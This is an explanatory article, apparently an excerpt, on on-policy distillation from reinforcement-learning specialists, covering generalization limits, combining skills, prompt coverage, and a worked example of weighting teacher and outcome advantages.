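Most of these results come from benchmarks that resemble the specialists' training tasks. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested problems beyond the specialist's training range. They started with a small model that had learned to solve artificial problems with 2 to 10 operations, and trained a specialist on problems with 11 to 14. A student distilled from the specialist recovered 93% to 96% of the specialist's improvement on problems with 11 to 14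 operations, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17, which neither model was trained on.

They then trained and distilled specialists using Qwen3-8B, an existing model that had already finished post-training. The specialists trained on three sets of mathematics problems. On the easier benchmarks, a student of a single specialist reached 97% of its teacher's score. But on harder competition problems, all the models got worse:

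| Model | Points lost on harder problems |
|---|---|
| Specialists | 11.4 |
| Student of one specialist | 8.6 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 15.7 |
| Student of two or three specialists | 11.2 |
| Student of Qwen3-32B | 3.0 |

Part of this loss comes from how the researchers divided the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as outside the training range if at least one specialist scored 97% or less of the original model's score on it, so that group contained only benchmarks where a specialist had already got worse. But this doesn't explain why students lost less than the specialists, or why they still lost ground when Qwen3-32B, which was generally better than the original model, was their teacher instead.

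The students also struggled to combine skills. One learned coding from one teacher and learned to handle long documents from another, and improved at both. But on coding tasks that involved long documents, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such combinations, students scored 24% below the best teacher on average. Mixed reinforcement learning had a similar gap of 26%, so distillation isn't the only cause of the problem.

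A wider range of prompts helped. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the teacher and replaced 10% of a set of school mathematics problems with problems from a broader collection. The student then did better than the original model on all five mathematics benchmarks, although the researchers scored the hardest ones by pass@8 in this test.

They also added coding prompts with the original model as the teacher, to preserve its existing skills. Xiaomi similarly used the starting model as one of its teachers. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8 to 67.5, slightly above the original model's, while its score on school mathematics fell by only 0.2 points. Distillation seems to preserve skills best when the prompts cover them, so developers need prompts for old skills as well as new ones.

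### Should the checks stay on?

Once the specialists have finished training, the developer can turn off the checks and rely on the specialists' grades. Ma and colleagues do this in their Qwen experiments, and the recipes for Motif 3 and Solar Open 2 also use the teacher signal alone. Xiaomi's default is to keep an outcome reward. It gives each token the sum

teacher advantage + α × outcome advantage

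where α sets the weight of the outcome. The outcome advantage can come from GRPO, so it is the same for every token in a rollout.

Suppose a coding specialist learned from tests that used only lists of odd length, and the developer has since added a test with ten numbers. The student writes eight median functions, of which two pass. In one of the others, the student sorts the list and then writes `return`, to which it gave a probability of 0.5. The specialist gives `return` a probability of 0.8, so its teacher advantage is log 1.6, or +0.47. The function fails the new test, so the function's outcome advantage is −0.58.

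One of the passing functions writes `if` at the same point. The student gave this a probability of 0.4 and the specialist gives it only 0.1, so the teacher advantage is log 0.25, or −1.39. The outcome advantage is +1.73. The results depend on α:

| α | `return` in the failing function | `if` in the passing function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.47 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | +0.18 | −0.52 |
| 1 | −0.11 | +0.35 |

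Training on the teacher signal alone makes the bug more likely and the correct function less likely. Adding the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5 weakens both effects, and a weight of 1 reverses them. But the check can correct the specialist's error only if the student sometimes writes a passing function. If all eight attempts fail, every outcome advantage is zero, and the student learns only from the teacher signal, which favours the bug.

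The right weight α is hard to choose. A specialist from the same starting model agrees closely with the student at most tokens, so the advantage it gives there is near zero. The outcome advantage of −0.58 applies to every token in the failing function, so a large α makes it outweigh much of the specialist's more precise feedback.

Keeping the checks also increases the compute required for each update. Ma and colleagues used eight rollouts per prompt to train their specialists, but only one for distillation. GRPO can't learn from a single rollout, because its reward is always equal to the group's mean. A developer who wants the outcome reward therefore has to sample several rollouts per prompt and keep running the tests and software environments that the specialists used.

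A developer can use the check to decide when to trust the specialist, rather than to add a reward. Huang and colleagues mention several recent methods that filter, gate or reweight the teacher's guidance in this way. In the median example, the specialist gives a positive advantage to a function that failed the check and a negative one to a function that passed. A simple gate could set both advantages to zero because they conflict with the check, while reweighting could halve them. Neither method would make the correct function more likely at that token, as the sum does when α is 1, but both would reduce the harm from the specialist's mistake.

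Xiaomi's results don't settle how much the outcome reward contributes. MiMo-V2-Flash slightly outperformed five of the six specialists trained with reinforcement learning, as one would hope if checks were correcting the teachers. But Ma and colleagues report the same scores and describe a final stage without an outcome reward. Their Qwen student, trained with the teacher signal alone, also beat its mathematics specialist by 1.7 points on AIME 2026, but trailed it by 3.3 points on AIME 2025.

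A small experiment by Wang and colleagues shows more directly what checks can add. They trained tiny models on two arithmetic operations separately, then tested them on combinations of the two. Distilled students improved quickly but levelled off at about 80% to 90%. Models trained with mixed reinforcement learning after a short round of SFT improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook them. The researchers designed the task so that a model of this size could reach 100%, which made it easier for reinforcement learning to succeed than on most real tasks.

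Developers can use the checks again after turning them off for distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* puts reinforcement learning after distillation, when the student has already learned most of what its teachers can offer. A second round like Ma's uses the checks to train the new specialists. Either way, the developer can repair a faulty test before using it again, which gives the student a chance to unlearn the specialist's mistake.
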